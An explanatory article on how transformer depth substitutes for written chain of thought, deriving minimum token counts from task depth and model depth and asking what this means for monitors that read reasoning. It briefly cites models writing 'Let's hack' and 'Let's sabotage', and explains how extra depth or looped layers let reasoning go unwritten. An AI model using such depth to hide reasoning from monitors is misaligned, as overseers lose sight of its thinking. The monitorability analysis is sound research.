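# How transformer depth trades against written chain of thought, and what the trade guarantees to a monitor

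## Two places a language model can reason: layers and written tokens

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one new token. When a problem needs several steps, the model can carry them out in two places. It can do some inside the layers, as arithmetic on long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. It can do others in a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer and uses as input for later tokens.

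Layers and written tokens can partly substitute for each other. A model that does more in each forward pass may need to write less, and a model that writes more can manage with fewer layers. The trade matters for safety because developers have a monitor, either a person or a program, read the chain of thought for signs of unwanted reasoning or behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples of what misbehaving models have written there. If a model does a step in its layers instead of writing it out, the monitor cannot read that step.

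### Tokens, layers and attention

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The vectors then go through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention compares the vector at each position with the vectors at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mixture to the original vector. The feed-forward part is a small network that transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The model adds that token to the end of the text and repeats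 the process.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, and it lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues call this restriction future masking in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023). Within a layer, the hardware can process thousands of prompt positions at once, but the layers must run in order because each takes the previous layer's output as its input.

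### Why results move only upward

We can draw the computation as a grid, with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer, starting with the first layer at the bottom. The vector in each cell depends only on cells one row down, in the same column or in columns to the left. Information can therefore move straight up or up and to the right, but never down. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most as many steps in one forward pass as there are layers. A longer prompt adds columns to the grid but no rows.

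Suppose a model with 40 layers works out an intermediate result in layer 38, and the rest of the computation needs ten more layers. Only two remain. Later positions can read the result through attention, but only from layer 39 on, so they also have just two layers left to use it. The model can get the layers it needs by writing the result as a token, which enters the next position at the first layer and can be processed by all 40.

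In the central figure of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, the only downward arrows run from the output at the top of one column to the input at the bottom of another, and two highlighted cells are connected only through such arrows. The paper therefore describes the chain of thought as working memory, which stores intermediate results that later steps can use.

A written token holds far less information than the vector that produced it. In the example model from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers each, a token carries at most about 17 bits. A complicated intermediate result may therefore take many tokens to write. Looped transformers apply the same block of layers several times before producing a token, which adds depth without writing anything.

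### Serial and parallel work

A limit on height matters more for some tasks than for others. One person adding 1,024 numbers has to do 1,023 additions, one after another. With 512 people, everyone adds one pair, half of them add the results in pairs, and so on. They still do 1,023 additions in total, but they finish in ten rounds. In contrast, a thousand people would be no faster than one at following a trail of 1,024 locked boxes, if each box opens only with a word found in the box before.

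Addition of this kind is parallel work, while the locked trail is serial. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same distinction with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the batch. According to the paper, research on scaling usually reports computation as a single number, which hides this difference.

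A task can also look more serial than it is. Suppose the boxes are unlocked, each holds a slip that names the next, and there is a helper at every box. Each helper reads their own slip, then copies down what the slip in the named box says, and so learns which box is two steps ahead. Repeating this with the new notes takes each helper four steps ahead, and ten rounds take them 1,024. The serial length of a task is therefore the length of the best method for it, which may be much shorter than the obvious one.

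### Circuit depth and four classes of problem

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, measures serial work by the depth of a Boolean circuit. A Boolean circuit is a diagram of gates joined by wires without loops, where each gate computes a simple function of bits such as AND, OR or NOT. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that with one processor per gate, a circuit finishes in time proportional to its depth, whatever its size, because gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time.

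The parallel work needs a limit, because otherwise a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make very hard tasks look shallow. Usually the size may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. Under that rule, theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes. Four of them matter here, and each is contained in the next.

| Class | What it contains | A typical problem |
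|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Problems that polynomial-size circuits solve at a constant depth, using gates with any number of inputs, among them majority gates, which output 1 if at least half their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two whole numbers |
| NC1 | Problems that polynomial-size circuits solve at a depth proportional to log n, using gates with at most two inputs | Finding the combined effect of a long list of shuffles of five objects |
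| NL | Problems that a machine solves with memory proportional to log n if it may guess at each step | Deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| P | Problems that an ordinary step-by-step computer solves in polynomial time | Working out what a given circuit outputs |

Each class is known to contain the one before it. Most theorists believe that each is also strictly larger, but nobody has proved this for any neighbouring pair, or even proved that TC0 and P differ. AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, is provably smaller than TC0 because it cannot tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Strobl and colleagues list one problem that is provably outside TC0, computing the permanent of a matrix, but theorists believe that this problem is outside P too.

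TC0 bears on transformers because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that constant-depth circuits with threshold gates, which are in effect weighted majority gates, can simulate any transformer whose internal numbers have about log n bits of precision. Intuitively, a layer mostly adds up long lists of numbers, which threshold gates can do at constant depth, so a fixed stack of layers also has constant depth. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that proving a problem lies outside TC0 would therefore prove that such a transformer cannot solve it in one pass.

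These theorems depend on the assumption about precision. Li and colleagues showed that if the numbers keep a fixed number of bits however long the input grows, one pass stays inside the smaller class AC0. The survey by Strobl and colleagues reports a reason for the log n assumption. With a fixed number of bits, every attention weight would round down to zero if attention were spread evenly over a long enough text.

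So the limit on what a forward pass can compute is a theorem, but the claim that a particular task exceeds that limit is nearly always a conjecture. The standard example is the shuffling problem in the table, which one pass cannot solve at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ, as theorists believe they do. Claims that a model "needs" its chain of thought for such a task depend on the same assumption.

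The complexity classes describe how worst-case difficulty grows as inputs get longer without limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most practical instances, or approximate the answer well enough to be useful. A deployed model also has a fixed context length and many layers, so a constant that the theory ignores may determine what it can compute without writing out its reasoning.

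According to Li and colleagues, a transformer's depth limits the number of serial steps it can perform when it answers directly, and that number rises to T when it can write T intermediate tokens. The benefit depends on how the chain's length grows with the input length n. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain whose length grows with log n adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to n adds power on sequential problems.

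### Task depth, hidden depth and the exchange rate

The task depth S is the fewest serial steps needed to do a task when any feasible amount of parallel work is allowed. S is about ten for the unlocked boxes and about a thousand for the locked ones. T is the number of tokens the model writes before it answers.

The third quantity, hidden serial depth or D, is the largest number of serial steps a model can take between readable tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who call it opaque serial depth, treat a model's whole run, with every forward pass feeding the next, as one large circuit. They mark the points in the circuit that a person can read, such as the prompt, the answer and each token of the chain of thought. For each marked point, they take the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes it from earlier marked points. D is the greatest of these depths. In an ordinary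 transformer with a readable chain, D is the depth of a single forward pass. If the chain is unreadable, its tokens are not marked, and D covers the computation across the whole chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this measure to a count of layers because it is hard to define a layer, for instance to decide whether a normalisation step counts as one. Deciding which points to mark still requires judgement, and one test they suggest is whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the marked text alone.

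When S is greater than D, the model has to pass some intermediate result through the text. When S is smaller, it could in principle do the whole task within its layers, without writing any intermediate results, although a trained model may not have learned a method shallow enough to do so.

The exchange rate is the number of written tokens that a given amount of extra depth saves on a given task. If four more layers let a model solve a puzzle with 50 written tokens instead of 250, the rate on that puzzle is 200 tokens for four layers. The rate may be very different on another puzzle. On the locked trail, extra depth saves only the steps that the added layers carry out themselves, while on the unlocked trail, a few more layers might eliminate most of the writing.

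Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal what a model is doing. Models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, though training could remove this habit. On hard enough tasks they have to think out loud, and this second reason depends on S being larger than D. Even then, the tokens might carry meanings that people cannot decode, and the part of the reasoning most important to a monitor might be short enough to fit inside the layers.

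Extra depth directly weakens the second reason, and commercial models may already use it. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a press report, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI built its Astra model as a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, did not deny it, and replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". How much a factor of two matters to a monitor depends on how many written tokens the extra depth can replace, and on how much reasoning can go unwritten before the monitor loses what it needs.

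## How many written tokens a long serial task forces

For a task of known depth, S and D together set a minimum for T, the number of tokens a model writes before it answers. A model that writes T tokens of reasoning and then gives a one-token answer makes T + 1 forward passes, one for each token.

The first written token depends only on the prompt, so at most D serial steps lead to it. The second token also depends on the first, and producing it takes at most D more steps, for a maximum of 2D. Each later token adds at most D more. The answer comes after T written tokens, so the longest serial run from the prompt to the answer is at most (T + 1) × D steps. Attending to vectors from earlier passes adds no depth, because results move only upward through the layers.

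If the model answers correctly on every input, then its whole run, viewed as one large circuit, does the task. No circuit of feasible size that does the task can be shallower than S, so S cannot exceed (T + 1) × D. Rearranging gives the bound:

T ≥ S/D − 1

With S = 10 and D = 4, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the model has to write at least two tokens, because two passes reach a depth of only 8 and three can reach 12. When S is no larger than D, the bound is zero or less and doesn't require any written tokens. A longer answer helps the model a little, because each answer token also brings a pass, so T + 1 becomes T plus the number of answer tokens.

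### Replacing a chain with a deeper network

The bound is a minimum, and a transformer may need far more tokens, partly because one token holds so little information. Li and colleagues proved that T tokens are enough for any task that a Boolean circuit with T gates can do. Their result depends on the circuit's size, whereas the bound depends on its depth. For a circuit 1,000 steps deep with 1,000 gates at each step, their construction writes about a million tokens, while the bound requires none if D is 1,000 or more. A real model could need any number in that range.

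Depth can also replace written tokens one at a time, using one pass through a block of layers for each token. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that for any transformer with L layers that writes m tokens of reasoning, there is another that gives the same output without writing them. This second transformer takes the prompt followed by m dummy tokens and runs a block of slightly more than L layers m times. On each run, it works out the next token of the original chain and, instead of writing it, stores it in the vector at the next dummy position. A counter at each position keeps the network from changing results it has already stored.

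A network about T times as deep can therefore always replace a chain of T tokens. For an 85-token chain in a 62-layer model, that network would have an effective depth of more than 5,000 layers.

Some designs fall between these extremes. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, start from a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing a token for each step. They then apply the network's block L times per token. Each token now covers L steps, so the number of tokens falls in proportion to the added depth, as in the bound. The construction assumes that the input is already in the network's memory in a particular arrangement, and it leaves out the computation needed to put it there. Zhou and Lu conjecture that the construction is relevant to real language models, but they don't test this experimentally.

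These constructions copy the original method step by step, so removing T tokens requires about T forward passes' worth of extra depth. A better parallel method can require far less extra depth.

### Counting the steps in a forward pass

To use the bound, we need a value for D. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate one by describing the network as a circuit and finding its longest path between readable points. They allow two kinds of gate, each counting as one step. One kind combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a smooth or piecewise smooth function to a single number. They assume all numbers have the same fixed number of bits, so a Boolean circuit can approximate any such function at a fixed depth, which they treat as one step.

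Each gate has only two inputs, so a sum of n numbers has to be computed by adding pairs, then adding pairs of the results, and so on. This takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so four numbers take two steps and 1,152 numbers take eleven. Multiplying a vector by a table of weights takes one step for all the multiplications, which happen at the same time, plus the steps for the sum. Rearranging numbers takes no steps, since it only changes where the wires go.

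Their small example is a network that takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and outputs one number. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which makes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the results (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
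- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the results, which makes 3.

The total is 9.

The same method works for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google. The smallest model analysed, with about a billion parameters, has 26 layers and uses vectors of 1,152 numbers. In 22 of the layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens. Each of these layers takes 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward part, 68 for four normalisations, which rescale the vector, and 2 for adding results back to it. In the other four layers, attention covers the whole context, which requires longer sums, so each layer takes 181 steps at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Looking up the input token, normalising one last time and scoring the vocabulary take another 48 steps. The total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490 steps.

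Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does the calculation from a model's code. Doing this by hand for a new architecture can take several hours, while the program takes a few seconds. Its figures for Gemma 3 are 27 to 29 per cent higher than those worked out by hand, because it misses some shortcuts that a person would notice, such as including a constant in a sum instead of adding it afterwards.

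| Model | Layers | Maximum context in tokens | D by hand | D by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | about 32,000 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. D grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with vector width and context length. Doubling the context of the 27B model adds just 20 steps.

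### A worked example

The example here is an invented task with S = 1,000,000, measured in the same steps as D. For Gemma 3 27B, 1,000,000 / 11,662 − 1 is 84.7, so the model must write at least 85 tokens. The table shows how the minimum falls for models two, four and eight times as deep.

| Depth relative to Gemma 3 27B | D | Fewest written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 11,662 | 85 |
| Twice | 23,324 | 42 |
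| Four times | 46,648 | 21 |
| Eight times | 93,296 | 10 |

Doubling the depth roughly halves the minimum number of written tokens. For a task of a million serial steps, the minimum is only a short paragraph for Gemma 3 27B and about a sentence for a model eight times as deep. The minimum for Gemma 3 27B reaches 10,000 tokens only when S exceeds 116 million.

### When the figure for D is too high

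Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their figures upper bounds because finding the shallowest circuit equivalent to a given network is probably intractable. The true depth may be much lower. For their small network, they give a figure of 9, but the true depth is 1. Once its weights are fixed, the network computes a function from one number to another whose graph consists of straight segments, and the rules allow a single gate to compute such a function.

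Overestimating D leaves the bound valid but weakens it, possibly by a lot. If the true depth of Gemma 3 27B were half the published figure, the example task would force 171 tokens, and it would still be true that the model must write at least 85. Underestimating D could make the formula require more tokens than the model needs.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the program on the newer Gemma 4 models at a context of 256,000 tokens. They got a depth of 13,750 for the model with 31 billion parameters but 21,235 for a smaller one with 26 billion. The smaller model is a mixture of experts, in which each token goes through only a few of the many sub-networks in a layer. Its code sorts the tokens so that each sub-network can process its share in one batch, then restores their order. The program counts this sorting as depth, although it only makes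 the code faster and adds no real depth. With S = 1,000,000, a D of 21,235 forces 47 tokens, while 13,750 forces 72.

Some steps count under the rules but can hardly contribute to reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 61 layers. Each layer runs two normalisation routines of 100 steps each, for a total of 12,200 steps across the model. Each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it cannot do any complicated hidden thinking. Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high depth as a flaw in their own measure. Without these routines, the longest remaining path is 25 per cent shorter.

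### Why a large S is hard to establish

Errors in S matter more because they can go in the unsafe direction. If S is smaller than we think, the calculated minimum is too high, and the model may be able to write fewer tokens.

The easiest mistake in estimating S is to count the steps a person would take. Suppose a prompt lists a million shuffles of five objects and asks for their combined effect. A person would apply them one at a time, which suggests an S of about a million. But any two successive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a network can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, and finish in 20 rounds. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* proves that a single transformer layer, applied about log₂ n times, can combine n shuffles this way. Twenty layers of Gemma 3 27B come to fewer than 4,000 steps, well below its D of 11,662. The bound therefore forces no tokens,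 although counting a person's steps suggested dozens. Pointer doubling, which the helpers used on the unlocked boxes, shortens other tasks just as much.

If a trained model writes a long chain for such a task anyway, the length comes from its training, because the bound covers only the tokens that the architecture forces the model to write.

One shallow circuit is enough to show that S is small, but proving that S is large requires ruling out every shallow circuit of feasible size. Counting inputs gives only a weak lower bound. Each gate takes at most two inputs, so a circuit of depth d can combine at most 2^d inputs. An answer that depends on a million input numbers therefore needs a depth of at least 20, far less than one pass of any Gemma model provides. Nobody has proved that any problem in P needs a depth that grows faster than log n, and such a proof would also show that TC0 and P differ.

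Stronger claims depend on conjectures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. Under common conjectures, no circuit of polynomial size and logarithmic depth can find the best plan in such a process. They take this to suggest that a shallow network would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

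Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, rely on a different conjecture. It concerns many machines that each hold only a small part of the input and together have to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. Under the conjecture, the number of rounds of messages they need grows at least as fast as log N. If so, to work out which points in a network are connected, a transformer of limited width needs a number of layers that grows at the same rate. That growth is slow, since log₂ N is only about 20 for a million points.

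Most of these conjectures describe how depth grows as inputs get longer, but the bound needs a number for one particular task. Even if planning needs more than logarithmic depth, S could still be 500 or five million for a planning problem with 10,000 possible states. "Polynomial size" also has no definite meaning for a single task. Sheffield and colleagues avoid this last problem by capping size at 10²⁶ gates, but the cap does not make a large S any easier to prove.

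Some artificial tasks come closer to having a known S. In iterated squaring, one of the tasks on which Li and colleagues tested small transformers, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeats. Theorists conjecture that no major shortcut exists for suitable divisors. If they are right, whoever sets the task can make S large by asking for more rounds. For everyday work such as writing software or planning a project, nobody has even conjectured a value of S.

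Any value of S is also a worst-case figure, and it applies only if the model does the work itself. If the model can write one line of code and have a computer run it, the computer may perform a million serial steps after the model has written only a dozen tokens. Sheffield and colleagues count such tools as outside the AI system when they measure its depth.

### Units of depth

S and D have to be in the same unit, which is easy to get wrong because the literature uses "depth" for several different counts.

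Gemma 3 27B has a depth of 62 layers, or 11,662 circuit steps. If S is 1,000,000 circuit steps, mistakenly dividing it by 62 layers gives a minimum of more than 16,000 tokens instead of 85. The opposite mistake makes the minimum too low. If a task needs 1,000 layers one after another, the model has to write at least 16 tokens, but dividing 1,000 by 11,662 suggests that it doesn't have to write any.

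The number of circuit steps also depends on which gates are allowed. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a multiplication, an addition and a ReLU can merge into one step, and a gate can take in four 16-bit numbers at once. They also compute much of the normalisation alongside other operations. Under these rules, a layer of Gemma 3 1B with short-range attention takes 73 steps instead of 169, and the whole model takes 1,954 instead of 4,490. The 1,954 figure can't be used in the bound with an S counted under the older rules, because the more powerful gates reduce the number of steps in the task as well as in the model.

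Theoretical papers often use coarser units. Sanford and colleagues count layers and rounds of messages, but not the computation done on a single position, however much there is. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) matches each step of a threshold circuit with one repeat of a looped transformer. A gate in such a circuit can take any number of inputs, so deciding whether most of a million bits are ones takes a single step. With two-input gates, counting the ones would take at least 20 steps.

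Informal descriptions are even less precise. The steps in a 200-step proof are operations that make sense to a mathematician, and each may involve a handful of circuit steps or many thousands. There is no standard way to convert proof steps into circuit steps.

Ratios are less sensitive to these choices. Gemma 3 27B is 2.4 times as deep as the 1B model in layers and 2.6 times as deep in circuit steps. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, calculating both depths under the same rules and with similar effort to find shortcuts. A developer could then disclose that a new model is twice as deep as an old one without revealing its design. Outsiders could infer that the minimum number of written tokens has roughly halved on any long serial task, but they would need a value for S to know whether it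 fell from 85 to 42 or from 8,500 to 4,250.

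## Problems where a little extra depth replaces many tokens

Doubling a model's depth halves the minimum number of written tokens only when the task requires many sequential steps. On tasks that only look serial, a few more layers can replace thousands of tokens, so no single ratio of layers to tokens holds for all tasks. The clearest example of a task that only looks serial is following a trail of links.

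### Pointer doubling

On the trail of unlocked boxes, each slip names the next box. If a model follows k links one at a time and writes the name of each box it reaches, it writes k tokens, and the last one is the answer.

Pointer doubling works on every box at once. The table shows it for eight boxes, with a helper at each.

| Box | Slip (one link ahead) | After round 1 (two ahead) | After round 2 (four ahead) |
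|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | B | C |
| B | G | C | F |
| C | H | F | A |
| D | B | G | H |
| E | A | D | G |
| F | E | A | B |
| G | C | H | E |
| H | F | E | D |

The helper at A starts with the name D. In round 1 this helper reads the slip in D, which names B, and so learns that B is two links ahead. In round 2 the helper reads the new note at B, which names C, four links ahead. After r rounds, every helper knows the box 2^r links ahead, so following k links takes about log₂ k rounds. Ten rounds cover 1,024 links, and 20 rounds cover 1,048,576. A helper can combine jumps of different lengths to follow a number of links that isn't a power of two. For example, 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, and following 1,000 links also takes ten rounds.

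The method does more work in total, since ten rounds on 1,024 boxes take 10,240 lookups, while walking the trail takes 1,024. Attention suits the method because every position can fetch something from another position within the same layer.

A network that does one round per layer can therefore use about ten layers in place of 1,024 written tokens. This is consistent with the bound T ≥ S/D − 1, because S is only ten rounds. If a model can do all ten in one forward pass, the bound requires no written tokens.

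A model with less depth can still jump several links per token. The next table compares this case with the locked trail, where each box opens only with a word from the previous box. The table's assumptions are that a model with no added layers follows one link per token, that each added layer does one more lookup at every position, and that the answer counts as a token.

| Added layers | Tokens for 1,048,576 locked boxes | Tokens for 1,048,576 unlocked boxes |
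|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 174,763 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 95,326 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 65,536 | 32 |
| 20 | 49,933 | 1 |

Each added layer opens one more box per token on the locked trail, but doubles the jump on the unlocked trail. Going from 10 added layers to 20 therefore roughly halves the tokens written on the locked trail and leaves only the answer to write on the unlocked one. On the unlocked trail, the saving per added layer falls from 524,288 tokens for the first layer to one token for the twentieth.

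The right-hand column describes one natural method, which may not be the shortest. With ten added layers, S is 20 rounds and D is about 10, so the bound requires only one token before the answer, while this method writes 1,023. The gap arises because a doubling round produces a new note for every box, but a written token carries only one name.

### The k-hop task

Sanford and colleagues proved that transformers can use pointer doubling on a task in which a string of letters determines the links. To make one hop, the solver finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter just after it. In the string baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a has a b just after it, so one hop leads to that b. The b before that one has a c just after it, so two hops lead to c. Every hop goes backwards, which suits a transformer whose attention reaches only earlier positions.

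The construction needs log₂ k layers, rounded down, plus two, which makes 12 layers for 1,024 hops. The first layer copies to each position the letter that came before it, the second finds single hops, and each later layer doubles the number of hops covered. The vectors can stay the same width as k grows. The proof assumes that a layer can do any computation on a single position, and that numbers have about log N bits for a text of N tokens. The paper also shows that this depth is close to the best possible for a transformer of limited width, if the well-known conjecture about telling one ring from two is true.

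A text of 128,000 tokens contains fewer than 128,000 hops, and the construction can follow that many with 18 layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. If they could do what the layers in the proof do, the model could follow any sequence of hops that fits in its context without writing a chain of thought.

Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model solving a k-hop problem must either write at least k tokens or have a large enough value of m × H × p, where m is the width of its vectors, H is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and p is the number of bits per number. For a text of N tokens, this product must grow at least in proportion to N/k⁶. The result doesn't depend on a conjecture, but it barely constrains models of realistic size. For ten hops, k⁶ is a million, so the second condition is easy to meet unless the text is much longer than a million tokens.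 For 1,024 hops, k⁶ is about 10¹⁸. The paper leaves open how many tokens a model with several layers would have to write.

The shortcut also depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and carry a limited memory. According to Sanford and colleagues, they need at least k layers for k hops unless that memory is very large. They also prove similar limits for several more efficient forms of attention, but *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes another efficient form that solves the k-hop task with depth proportional to log k.

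### Regular languages and graphs

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves similar results for two broader families of problems. The first is recognising regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right, such as all strings with an even number of ones. Each symbol changes the machine's state in a fixed way. A transformer can combine these changes in pairs, as it can with shuffles, and so process n symbols in about log₂ n rounds.

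The construction uses four layers per round plus five more, and the number of rounds is rounded up to a whole number. A model with 32 layers can therefore handle strings of 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000 because those figures leave out the rounding. A second version repeats one block of eight layers and works for strings of any length with the same weights. The proofs simplify attention slightly by having each position attend only to its highest-scoring positions.

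The second problem, graph connectivity, is to decide whether a route exists between two points in a graph, a set of points joined by links. The network processes every pair of points at once. After r rounds, it has marked every pair connected by a route of at most 2^r links. In the next round, it marks a pair if both points are already marked as connected to some midpoint. For n points this takes 2 log₂ n + 18 layers, with the logarithm rounded up, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points.

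To test every possible midpoint for every pair in parallel, the construction needs n³ filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem but give the network extra positions to compute in. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and more than a billion for 1,024, so a network could have enough layers for the task and still be unable to do it this way. For graphs with two-way links, Sanford and colleagues have a construction of logarithmic depth that needs no filler tokens, although its vectors get wider as the graph grows.

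Chains of logarithmic length are much weaker than logarithmic depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 if it writes a number of tokens at most proportional to log n. This is because the number of possible chains of this length grows only polynomially with n. With a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, there are only 1,024 chains of ten tokens. A shallow circuit can check all the chains in parallel, compare each token with the one the model would have written, and pick the chain that matches throughout. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer with a chain of this length cannot solve the shuffling problem at every length, but a transformer whose depth grows with log n can.

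Merrill and Sabharwal note that logarithmic depth is not enough for the hardest problems in P, such as computing the output of a given circuit, unless every problem in P has a polynomial-size circuit whose depth is at most some power of log n, which most theorists doubt.

They also trained transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects, with up to 1,024 shuffles each. The models had between 6 and 24 layers and had to give the combined effect after every shuffle. For each depth, the researchers took the best of several training runs and recorded the longest point at which the model was still at least 95 per cent accurate. If d is the number of layers and n is that length, the results closely fit

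d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Under this formula, a model with 6 layers can track about 23 shuffles, and one with 24 layers can track about 313. Doubling the number of shuffles takes 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in the theoretical construction. A model that wrote down the result after each shuffle would need 313 tokens to track 313 shuffles.

Extra width helped far less than extra depth. In models with six layers, doubling the width of the vectors let them track only about seven more shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors of more than 500 trillion numbers each to track 313 shuffles.

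### Questions made of smaller questions

Many problems branch into independent subproblems. To find the US state whose highest mountain is the lowest, a solver first has to find the highest mountain in every state, and those 50 searches can happen at the same time. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies an abstract version of such problems, called compositional reasoning questions.

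Each question is a tree in which every node carries a vector. A leaf's answer is its own vector. Every other node is a sub-question, and its answer is whichever of its children's answers has the largest dot product with the node's own vector. The root's answer is the answer to the whole question. With suitable vectors, the same rule can evaluate any formula built from AND, OR and NOT.

A transformer can solve all the sub-questions on one level of the tree in one layer. A balanced tree of 1,023 nodes, with two nodes below each sub-question, has 511 sub-questions on nine levels, so about nine layers are enough. A two-layer transformer can answer the same question with a chain of thought, by solving the sub-questions one at a time from the bottom up. The theorem allows n tokens for a tree of n nodes, or 1,023 here. Both constructions assume that the vector for each position already encodes where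 the node belongs in the tree. A model that reads ordinary text would have to compute this first.

The number of levels can exceed the task depth. A lopsided tree might have hundreds of levels, and the construction would then need hundreds of layers. But evaluating formulas of AND, OR and NOT is in NC1, so circuits of logarithmic depth can evaluate even lopsided formulas.

Nobody knows whether the chain has to be as long as n when the model's numbers have about log n bits. Yehudai and colleagues show that a fixed-depth transformer needs more than logarithmically many tokens if TC0 and NC1 differ, and their construction uses n tokens. With a fixed number of bits, a 2025 result by Amiri and colleagues implies that the chain must grow in proportion to n.

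### Observed length and necessary length

The length of a chain depends heavily on what the model writes at each step. Yehudai and colleagues compare their method for arithmetic with an earlier one that copies out the whole remaining expression after each step. For an expression of 1,000 symbols, the earlier method takes about 500,000 tokens. Theirs writes only the result of each step, which takes at most 1,000 tokens, at least when the input already marks the order of operations. A network with enough layers may not have to write anything.

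A long observed chain therefore doesn't show that a long chain was necessary. Rearranging the bound gives S ≤ (T + 1) × D, so if a model reliably solves a task after writing T tokens, we learn the task's maximum depth but not the minimum a monitor needs. A model might write 1,024 box names for the locked trail and 1,024 for the unlocked trail, and the two chains would look alike. With ten more layers, the model could skip the chain for the unlocked trail but would still have to write dozens of tokens for the locked one.

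Taking the chain away is a better test. If a model can no longer do the task when it has to answer immediately, that model needed the chain. But it may have needed the chain only because it never learned the shallow method, in which case further training could remove the need without adding layers.

The k-hop construction also shows why a modest increase in depth can matter. With L layers, it can follow any trail of fewer than 2^(L−1) hops, so 12 layers reach 2,047 hops and 24 layers reach more than eight million. Doubling the depth could therefore remove the need to write any tokens for trails between those lengths, which the 12-layer model had to write out. By contrast, doubling the depth on a deep serial task only cuts the number of tokens the model has to write by about half.

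### Whether training finds the shallow method

The constructions are existence proofs. They show that some set of weights solves the task, but training might never find those weights.

Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six layers to make up to 16 hops through strings of about 100 letters. Each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could make, and the six-layer model could make all 16. Its attention patterns resembled pointer doubling, with heads in successive layers attending to positions one, two, three and eight hops away. Models trained on 3,000 examples did almost as well as those with unlimited data, but models trained on 1,000 did badly on most versions of the task. A six-layer model trained on 1,000 examples could still make three hops, apparently by making one hop in each of three successive layers.

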